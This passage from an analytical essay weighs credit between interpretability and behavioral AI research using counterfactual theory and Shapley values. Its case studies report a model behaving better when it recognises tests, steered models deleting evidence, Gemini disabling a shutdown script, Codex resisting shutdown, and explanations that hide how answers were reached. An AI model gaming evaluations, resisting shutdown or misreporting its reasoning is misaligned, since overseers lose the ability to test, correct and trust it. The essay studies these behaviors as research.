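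This theory has more trouble with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If her rock had vanished just before impact, Billy's would still have shattered the bottle, so the last link in the causal chain from her throw to the shattering is missing. Lewis later revised his theory because of doubts about how it handled preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. In the later version, as Goh (2020) explains it, a cause influences its effect, so that changing the cause in various ways would have changed the effect. For example, if the probe had run in May, the developer would have learned of the trigger then.

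Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles the case of Suzy and Billy by holding some facts fixed as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Similarly, the behavioral team did not report the trigger. If we hold that fixed and nobody runs the probe, the developer never finds out about the trigger.

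Simultaneous reports are more difficult, and the definitions disagree about them. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who each drop a match that could have burned down the forest alone. Their definition makes each match a cause, because it allows them to suppose that the other arsonist never lit his. Halpern's later definition doesn't allow that, so only the two matches together are a cause, and each is part of it. Lewis declined to discuss such cases because he lacked "firm naive opinions" about them.

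A field can cause a discovery without affecting whether people ever learn of it. Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that "cause" has two meanings. One event can produce another, or the second can depend on the first, meaning that it would not have happened without it. Counterfactual value measures only dependence. When a company writes that a probe "led to" a fix, it is making a claim about production, which can be true even if the probe's counterfactual value was close to zero.

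Halpern and Pearl also discuss a forest that burned in June but would have burned in May if heavy rain in April had not kept it wet. They say the rain didn't cause the fire, but did cause it to happen in June rather than May. Similarly, the probe made the difference between learning about the trigger in March and in November, so an estimate of the probe's counterfactual value should count those eight months.

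### The Shapley value

These definitions can identify a cause, but they don't give a number for its share of the credit. The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, does. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time. Each receives whatever the project's value rises by when they join, and the Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order. For contributor i,

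φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of contributors, S is any group that doesn't include i, |S| is the group's size, and v(S) is the value the group would achieve alone. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

With only two fields there are two orders, and the formula becomes

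interpretability's share = ½ · v(interpretability alone) + ½ · [v(both) − v(behavioral alone)].

This table applies the formula to four invented findings. Marginal value is what the world would lose if it had only the other field.

| | Interpretability alone | Behavioral alone | Both | Marginal values (interpretability, behavioral) | Shapley shares (interpretability, behavioral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
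| Either field is enough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Interpretability is enough, behavioral work gets part of the way | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40, 0 | 70, 30 |
| Interpretability only adds to behavioral work | 0 | 60 | 100 | 40, 100 | 20, 80 |
| The finding needs both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100, 100 | 50, 50 |

In the second row, the 60 could mean that behavioral researchers would have found the trigger late enough to lose 40% of the benefit. Interpretability adds 100 if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, which averages to 70. In the third row, it adds 0 if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, which averages to 20.

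Interpretability's marginal value is 40 in both of these rows, but its Shapley share of the credit is 70 in one and 20 in the other. The marginal value depends only on what interpretability adds to behavioral research, while the Shapley share also depends on what interpretability could have done alone.

### The case for sharing credit

Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that people who want to do good should divide credit by Shapley value instead of using simple counterfactuals. If Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, each has a counterfactual value of zero, ignoring any delay. The Shapley value gives each half the credit.

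The formula is the only one with four properties. The shares add up to the total, which, as *Shapley values an introductory example* points out, avoids double-counting. Equal contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor's shares in two separate projects add up to their share in the two combined. (Sempere thinks the rule about contributors who add nothing may follow from the other three. It doesn't, because dividing the total equally among everyone, including bystanders, satisfies those three.)

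Sempere also argues that counterfactual reasoning can lead people to choose badly. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both fund the joint project, it would have failed without either one's money, so each gets counterfactual credit for all 15 units and prefers it to a separate project. Together they produce 15 units instead of the 20 they could have produced separately. Under the Shapley value, each gets credit for only 7.5 units of the joint project, so both choose the separate ones.

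*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. But the Shapley value fails as a guide to action in a slight variation of Sempere's example.

### Choosing the next grant

Suppose Bob has already paid his half of the joint project and can't get the money back. If Alice pays the other half, she adds 15 units, while a separate project would add only 10. Her Shapley value for the joint project is still only 7.5, so if she went by Shapley values she would choose the separate one, and the world would lose 5 units. Treating Bob's payment as a fact about the world fixes this, because Alice is then the only contributor and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual value.

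Parfit had made a similar objection to dividing a benefit into equal shares. In his example, four people are needed to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If all five raise the lift, each person's equal share is 20 lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the fifth person would save no one by joining them, and the ten others would die. The Shapley value also gives each of the five 20 lives.

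Shares can also mislead in the opposite direction, by understating each person's contribution when a project needs everyone. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a restatement of Parfit's argument, describes two people who together save two lives, where neither could have saved anyone alone. If each would act whatever the other did, each should count two lives saved, because two people would die if either did not act.

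A funder considering interpretability is usually in Alice's later position, since behavioral research already exists and will continue. In the second and third rows of the table, adding interpretability gains 40 units, so it is worth funding in both cases if it costs less than that, even though its share of the credit is 70 in one and 20 in the other.

Marginal values can also mislead, because each is calculated as if everything else stays in place. When either field alone is enough to make the discovery, each has a marginal value of zero, so a funder who supports both might cut both and lose all 100 units. Such a funder should compare the total value of funding both fields, either one alone, or neither, which doesn't require dividing the credit.

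Shapley shares are better for dividing a fixed reward after the work is finished, because they add up to the total value of the result. If each field received its marginal value from a prize of 100 units, both would get nothing when either could have made the discovery alone, and each would get 100 when the discovery needed both, for a total of 200. Two organizations that report their past impact to the same donors have a similar problem, because each can honestly claim all of a joint result.

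### Who counts as a contributor

When either field could have found the trigger alone, each gets half the credit. But if behavioral research consists of two independent groups, each of which would have found it alone, there are three equal contributors. Interpretability's share then falls to a third, although nobody has done anything different. If interpretability also counts as two groups, its share returns to half. A field could therefore gain credit just by dividing itself into smaller teams.

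The effect reverses when a finding needs interpretability and any one behavioral group. Treating behavioral research as two interchangeable groups raises interpretability's share from 50 to 67, because interpretability now completes the finding in every order where it doesn't join first. Similarly, in Sempere's example of a job with two equally qualified applicants, the organization offering the job receives two-thirds of the credit. But if the finding needs both behavioral groups as well as interpretability, each of the three gets 33.

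These differences can be large. In another of Sempere's invented examples, a government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all essential.

One remedy is to divide the credit between the two fields first and then within each, so that splitting a field into teams can't change its total. But people would still have to agree on what counts as interpretability and on whether to include others, such as the developer who fixes the trigger. If either field could make the discovery but only the developer can make the fix, the developer gets 67 and each field gets 17.

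### Values for worlds that never existed

We can observe only what the two fields achieved together. To calculate interpretability's marginal value, we also have to estimate what behavioral research would have achieved alone, which is already difficult. To calculate its Shapley share, we must further estimate what interpretability would have achieved without behavioral research, which is harder to imagine.

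Interpretability's share of the credit depends on whether the estimator removes only the behavioral researchers or their methods too. If only the researchers disappear, interpretability researchers can still type prompts and read the answers, so they might achieve nearly all of the 100 units alone. If the methods disappear too, nobody looks at what the model writes, and interpretability researchers could hardly tell which patterns in the activations mattered, so their work alone might be worth close to zero. If behavioral research alone is worth 60, interpretability's share is about 70 in the first case and about 20 in the second, while its marginal value is 40 in both.

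The problem grows quickly with the number of contributors. Ten research groups can form 1,023 combinations, at most one of which has existed. Sempere notes that approximations can make the calculation manageable, but they can't supply the values of combinations that never existed.

### When one field suggests and the other tests

The two fields often work in sequence. Suppose interpretability researchers using a sparse autoencoder find signs that a model gives worse medical advice to people who mention they have no insurance, and a behavioral team then confirms this with several thousand prompts. If the developer would have ignored the signs without that test, and the behavioral team would never have thought to look, the finding needed both fields and each gets half the credit.

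These shares don't depend on who acts first. Sempere compares a government that builds vaccination clinics with a charity that sends reminders. Whichever acts second can seem to deserve all the credit, because nothing happened until it acted. If researchers got credit on that basis, each field would do best to wait for the other to publish and then claim the whole result.

Interpretability's share depends heavily on how likely the behavioral team was to think of the question anyway. If the chance was 60%, behavioral research alone is worth 60 and interpretability's share falls to 20. If the chance was 90%, it falls to 5. Karvonen's team found that older language models could often guess a published cause from a description of the behavior alone, so a suggestion from an internal tool may sometimes deserve very little credit.

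The value to divide should also exclude the effort spent testing suggestions, including false leads. If the autoencoder made 20 suggestions, only one of which was right, and each took 2 units of effort to test, the finding's value falls from 100 to 60, and each field's share is 30.

A test can also be valuable because it refutes a suggestion. Suppose a behavioral test stops the developer from wasting 30 units acting on a false suggestion. The Shapley value gives the test +15 and the suggestion −15, which add up to the pair's combined value of zero. But once the suggestion is public, the test is worth the full 30 to someone deciding whether to pay for it.

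The same difference in timing affects true suggestions. Once a suggestion is public, it has already been paid for, and a test that nobody else would run adds 100 units. Before the suggestion exists, funding it adds 100 units only if somebody will test it. If there is a 30% chance of that, the suggestion has an expected value of 30 units, and a funder might do better to pay for tests of published suggestions.

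## Four interpretability findings and their behavioral alternatives

Credit is harder to divide for real findings, which have less complete records, than for invented ones, where whoever invents the finding also decides what each field could have done alone. Four findings from 2025 about language models show how much the division of credit can vary.

### A model that recognized its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran it through 100 honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model learns that a compliance scan will soon expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during an unlogged maintenance window. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 100, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, took misaligned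 actions in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the finished model's activations with those of an earlier training snapshot. Features for fake or suspicious content and for fiction had become more active on tests like these. To find out whether this affected the model's behavior, the researchers steered it away from each of 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to recognizing a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of opposite prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

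All 14 changes made the model mention tests less often. Some also brought misaligned actions back. The rate was 8–9% for the most effective direction and 0–5% for most of the others. Steering away from ten random features produced no misaligned actions.

The 8% misalignment rate is the highest of 14 results on one set of prompts, and the direction with the largest effect isn't necessarily the most accurate. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate rose from zero to only a few percent, and on scenarios about financial crime, it stayed at zero. The common summary, that measured misalignment fell to 0% and interpretability revealed a true rate of 8%, overstates these results.

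The directions may also have represented more than awareness of tests. If steering also weakened the model's ethical reasoning, the misbehavior wouldn't show what Sonnet 4.5 would do outside a test. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out. In the maintenance-window scenario, the steered model deleted the files without the written reasoning that usually precedes such an act, so the steering may have made it reason badly.

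Behavioral researchers had already seen much of this. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous mentions 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo also noticed that the model was sometimes more honest when its written reasoning showed awareness of a test. It warned that this might partly explain the model's low deception rates, a suspicion close to the interpretability finding.

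A behavioral experiment by Anthropic also supported this conclusion. An AI agent invented scenarios and played them out with the model. When Anthropic added a filter that rejected implausible scenarios, the model's awareness of tests fell by about 25% and its misaligned behavior rose by about 5%. This is weaker evidence than the steering results, because more realistic scenarios may also be more tempting.

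*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reviews related work on other models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added thoughts about being evaluated to models' written reasoning, or removed them, and found that such thoughts made the models take fewer covert actions. This method requires no access to activations.

Interpretability added evidence about awareness that the model did not express. In the maintenance-window scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never mentioned a test when it refused to delete the files, yet steering it away from test awareness reversed its decision. A transcript can't show this unspoken awareness directly. Anthropic did get a similar hint from the model's outputs by exaggerating the differences between the word probabilities of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. The exaggerated version sometimes called a scenario a test when the ordinary model had not.

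Behavioral researchers have other ways to look for unspoken awareness. They can ask the model whether it is being tested, a method that predates Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute tested the early snapshot this way and found it about as good as earlier models at telling tests from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK institute results in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time when asked afterward, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so anyone who counted only mentions would have concluded that awareness was disappearing. But asking may make a model realize it was being tested when it hadn't noticed during the test. Another method, which Heidari and colleagues attribute to Aranguri, inserts sentences about being tested into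 the model's output and measures the probability the model assigns to them.

Internal tools have not reliably detected unspoken awareness of being tested in individual conversations. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to avoid discussing tests in its reasoning. Linear probes, activation oracles and a tool called the Jacobian Lens could not reliably predict the sign from earlier activations. But with a prompt stating that the model belonged to the family that uses the sign, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from one multiple-choice exam and on only 0.2% of scenarios from a suite like Anthropic's. The failure therefore mostly concerns the model's recognition of exam questions, which may be quite different from its recognition of a honeypot.

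Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in a real situation as extreme as a honeypot. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test awareness can't be the main reason for the model's better scores, because it also improved in situations it couldn't distinguish from ordinary use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

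### Estimating the months gained

A fair statement of this finding is that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior on tests depended partly on recognizing them as tests, even when it didn't say so. To estimate the finding's counterfactual value, we imagine removing Anthropic's work on activations and leaving every behavioral team as it was.

The estimate needs three inputs, and all of these ranges are assumptions:

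- **The rediscovery rate, λ**, is between 0.5 and 6 per year, with a central value of 2. Apollo's suspicion and the realism filter suggest that behavioral researchers were close, which would make the average wait about two months. But in August 2026, Heidari and colleagues still described the evidence on whether awareness changes behavior as mixed, which makes an average wait of two years believable.
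- **The relevance window, H**, is between three months and two years, with a central value of nine months. Nine months is roughly the time from Sonnet 4.5's release to Anthropic's report on Sonnet 5. Two years allows for decisions about how to test later models.
- **The chance that behavioral researchers would never have found it, q**, is between 0% and 20%, with a central value of 5%.

With the speed-up formula and an allowance for q, the finding adds

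months gained = 12 × [qH + (1 − q)(1 − e^(−λH))/λ].

| Estimate | λ (per year) | H (years) | q | Months gained | Share of gross value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 0.25 | 0% | 1.6 | 52% |
| Central | 2 | 0.75 | 5% | 4.9 | 54% |
| High | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 16.9 | 71% |

The high estimate is more than ten times the low one. The next table shows which input affects the estimate most by changing one at a time and keeping the other two at their central values.

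| Input changed | Months gained | Share of gross value |
|---|---|---|
| λ from 6 to 0.5 | 2.3 to 7.6 | 26% to 84% |
| H from 0.25 to 2 | 2.4 to 6.8 | 80% to 28% |
| q from 0% to 20% | 4.7 to 5.5 | 52% to 61% |

The rediscovery rate has the largest effect, followed closely by the length of the window. The chance that nobody else would ever have made the finding hardly matters over a window this short.

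The shares in the first table vary little because the low estimate combines fast rivals with a short window, and their effects roughly cancel out. Other combinations would change the share much more. It would be 8% with fast rivals, a two-year window and q at zero, and 95% with slow rivals, a three-month window and q at 20%.

Better evidence about λ would narrow the range of estimates the most, and some of that evidence probably exists. If Apollo or Anthropic had already planned in September 2025 to rerun the honeypots with more realistic prompts, λ should be near the top of its range, which would lower the estimate. The estimate would also be lower if Anthropic's interpretability researchers would otherwise have done behavioral work. If that work had raised λ from 2 to 3, the central figure would be 3.8 months.

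These are months of benefit, and the benefit per month may have been small. The finding didn't stop the release, and there was little reason for it to, because even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, which was already on the market. Anthropic concluded that it urgently needed more realistic tests, but the transcripts alone supported that conclusion. Anthropic also relied on what the model wrote when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. According to a passage that Willison quotes, it decided not to report full results on three extreme scenarios because the model so often said it was being tested.

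The clearest effect was on later testing, since Anthropic has included a similar steering experiment in another model's system card. The finding may also be wrong about Sonnet 4.5. If it has a 70% chance of being right, and a wrong finding is worth nothing, the central estimate falls to 3.4 months.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI, reported that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. That July, DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked through a series of math problems by typing commands on a computer. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and it could see the shutdown script. Sometimes Gemini disabled the script, even when told to allow the shutdown.

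Gemini's behavior looked like self-preservation. The team first read the model's written reasoning, since that took the least effort. Gemini seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, which would keep it from finishing. The researchers then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini complied every time, and the team stopped without using any tools to examine the model's internals.

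Interpretability researchers made this discovery by studying behavior, without using activations or weights. Their experience may have helped, but other people could have made the discovery soon afterward. Anyone who could run Gemini could have tried the clearer prompt, though reading the model's reasoning may have been harder for outsiders. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how changes to a test environment affect models' behavior, had to restrict its analysis of test awareness to models whose reasoning was consistently available. For many other models, the reasoning was available only in summary or not at all.

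The experiment shows that the prompt's wording controlled the behavior. It doesn't quite show that Gemini had no preference for staying on, because a model with a weak preference might also obey a clear order. Even 100 compliant runs in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

Palisade later found that some versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The DeepMind team couldn't examine these models' internals because OpenAI keeps their weights private. They guessed that models specialized for coding tend to treat a shutdown script as a puzzle. Behavioral researchers could test this by replacing the script with an equally tempting file unrelated to shutdown. If the models tampered with both equally often, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

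### Explanations that don't match the calculation

In the third case, behavioral researchers made the discovery first. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. For example, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models shifted toward the answers the cues suggested, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the cue. Turpin and colleagues showed this from outputs alone, by adding a cue and seeing what changed.

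Almost two years later, in March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

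The tracing had no counterfactual value for the general claim that models can give false explanations of their reasoning. It did add an account of what the model was doing instead. It also showed a mismatch between explanation and computation when the answer was correct and nobody had planted a misleading cue. Turpin's method can detect a mismatch only when there is something in the prompt to change. But tracing a single sum doesn't show how often explanations are false.

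A behavioral researcher could partly infer the same mechanism from the model's errors. If the model calculates a sum's rough size and last digit separately, its wrong answers to harder sums should often be off by a multiple of ten. A model that carries digits could make the same mistake by failing to carry, so the researcher would need to test many sums to distinguish the two explanations. Even then, some other method might fit the errors just as well.

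The same Anthropic study included a problem whose answer the model couldn't easily calculate. Given a suggested answer, the model worked backward and chose intermediate steps that would lead to it. Changing the suggestion and checking whether the answer changed would have revealed the same influence without examining the model's internals. The tracing also showed where the suggestion entered the calculation, which could help someone fix the problem.

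Behavioral methods for this question have also become less effective. In the Sonnet 4.5 report, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning was faithful, because its best earlier tests relied on subtle misbehavior that recent models rarely show. Internal methods could replace those tests, but Anthropic didn't report one that did. It read transcripts and, on that basis, expected the reasoning to be reasonably faithful.

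The arithmetic result is hard to connect to any decision, since nobody would release or withhold a model because of how it adds two-digit numbers. If the result is very valuable, that is because it shows that the tracing method works, so its value should depend on what researchers later learn with the method.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the same 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit." When they added a feature for "green,"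 it wrote a line ending in "green."

Behavioral researchers already knew that models could write rhyming verse, but fluent rhymes are weak evidence of planning. A model that never looked ahead would presumably get stuck more often at the end of a line. However, each word in the second line affects which endings are likely, so a model that improvised would also produce lines whose early words fit the rhyme. Sampling thousands of couplets wouldn't easily show whether the model chose the ending first or the earlier words led it there.

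A more direct behavioral test would be to tell the model after the first line not to use "rabbit" and see whether the opening of the second line changed. A change might mean the model had been planning for "rabbit," but it could also come from mentioning the word in the instruction. Asking the model what word it has in mind doesn't help much, since it may choose one only when asked, and the arithmetic example is a reason to distrust its answer.

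Of the four cases, this one seems to have needed internal access the most, though a clever experimenter might eventually find a convincing behavioral test. If there was a 50% chance that behavioral research would never have established the finding, interpretability added at least half of the finding's gross value, whatever λ and H are.

Later work suggests that the finding depends on the model and on how researchers define planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) found that the small open model Gemma-2-2B improvised on the same poetry task. *What's the plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) found that steering a range of open models at the end of the first line changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with about 1 billion weights. The steering vectors used are much simpler than Anthropic's tracing method, so even if the discovery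 required studying activations, it may not have required such an elaborate method.

As with the arithmetic finding, interpretability's large share of the credit doesn't mean the result is very valuable. It is somewhat useful to people who monitor a model's written reasoning, because it shows that the model can prepare for a later word without writing anything down. But planning one line ahead is very different from secretly planning a harmful act, and no published release decision appears to have depended on this result.

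### Two readings of the four cases

A skeptic can read these cases as a list of easier alternatives to interpretability. People explained Gemini's behavior by reading its reasoning and editing a prompt. Almost two years before the arithmetic result, they already knew that models' explanations could be false. Transcripts and a realism filter had revealed much of the problem with Sonnet 4.5. The rhyme finding has not obviously changed what anyone did. The skeptic can also point to the CHIVE team's warning that most published case studies lack a comparison with somebody who only read the transcript.

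Defenders put more weight on how the discoveries began. In the poetry case, researchers found the opposite of what they expected. In the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, comparing snapshots revealed features for fake and fictional content without anyone naming them first. Behavioral researchers could have tested either idea once they had it, and Shapley shares would give both fields some of the credit. But behavioral researchers might have taken a long time to think of either idea. This argument is stronger for the rhymes, because a growing number of remarks about tests had also led Anthropic to investigate awareness in Sonnet 4.5.

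The defenders also argue that internal evidence can be valuable even when it repeats a behavioral result, because the two methods fail in different ways. The value of this additional evidence depends on how much the methods' errors overlap.

For awareness of tests, the overlap is difficult to measure. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on six open models, and at their best layers the probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But on individual prompts, a probe's score was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction did at least as well. The probes could have detected unspoken awareness or something else, such as the writing style of benchmark questions.

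Both readings also rely on famous cases with unusually good records. A random sample of interpretability findings would probably include many that nobody has compared with any alternative.

### Research that loses to today's baseline

Some critics of DeepMind's change of direction object to judging research this way at all. Interpretability tools are slower and more expensive. If every project has to beat a good prompt, only those that improve a score will survive, even if others taught researchers more about how models work. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what mechanics or evolution would be useful for, and a funder who demanded a practical advantage within a few years might have rejected both.

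The Sonnet 4.5 case partly supports this objection. Four of the 14 directions that Anthropic used came from pairs of opposite prompts, a technique Turner and colleagues developed for steering vectors in 2023. A funder who compared steering with simply telling the model what to do might have stopped funding steering research at the time. Similarly, the agents that Chen's team assigned to work on jailbreaks used an internal direction for refusal that interpretability researchers had identified two years earlier.

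These examples include only research that succeeded. To know whether curiosity is a good guide, we would also need to count the projects that never led to anything, most of which are easy to forget. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and thinks some researchers should pursue it. But it argues that too many already do, because they enjoy it, and recommends checking after a couple of weeks whether a project has produced something that helps with a concrete task.

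The disagreement depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Suppose a project costs 5 units, performs worse than a behavioral baseline today, and has a 10% chance of making possible a later finding worth 100. Its expected value is 10 units, so it is worth funding. If the chance is 3%, it isn't. The estimate should also subtract whatever part of the later finding's value others would have supplied anyway. If behavioral researchers would have supplied half, the project with a 10% chance only breaks even. Researchers can claim a 10% chance of leading to a valuable finding for any project that fails a comparison, so funders are wary of this argument.

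One possible compromise is to require a baseline when researchers claim that an internal tool found something useful, but not when they only describe how a model works. The baseline would show what somebody could have learned without the tool. Funders could also reserve a fixed part of their budget for work that doesn't have to beat a baseline, and keep a list of every such project, including the failures. After several years, they could count how many had contributed to a finding that changed a decision.
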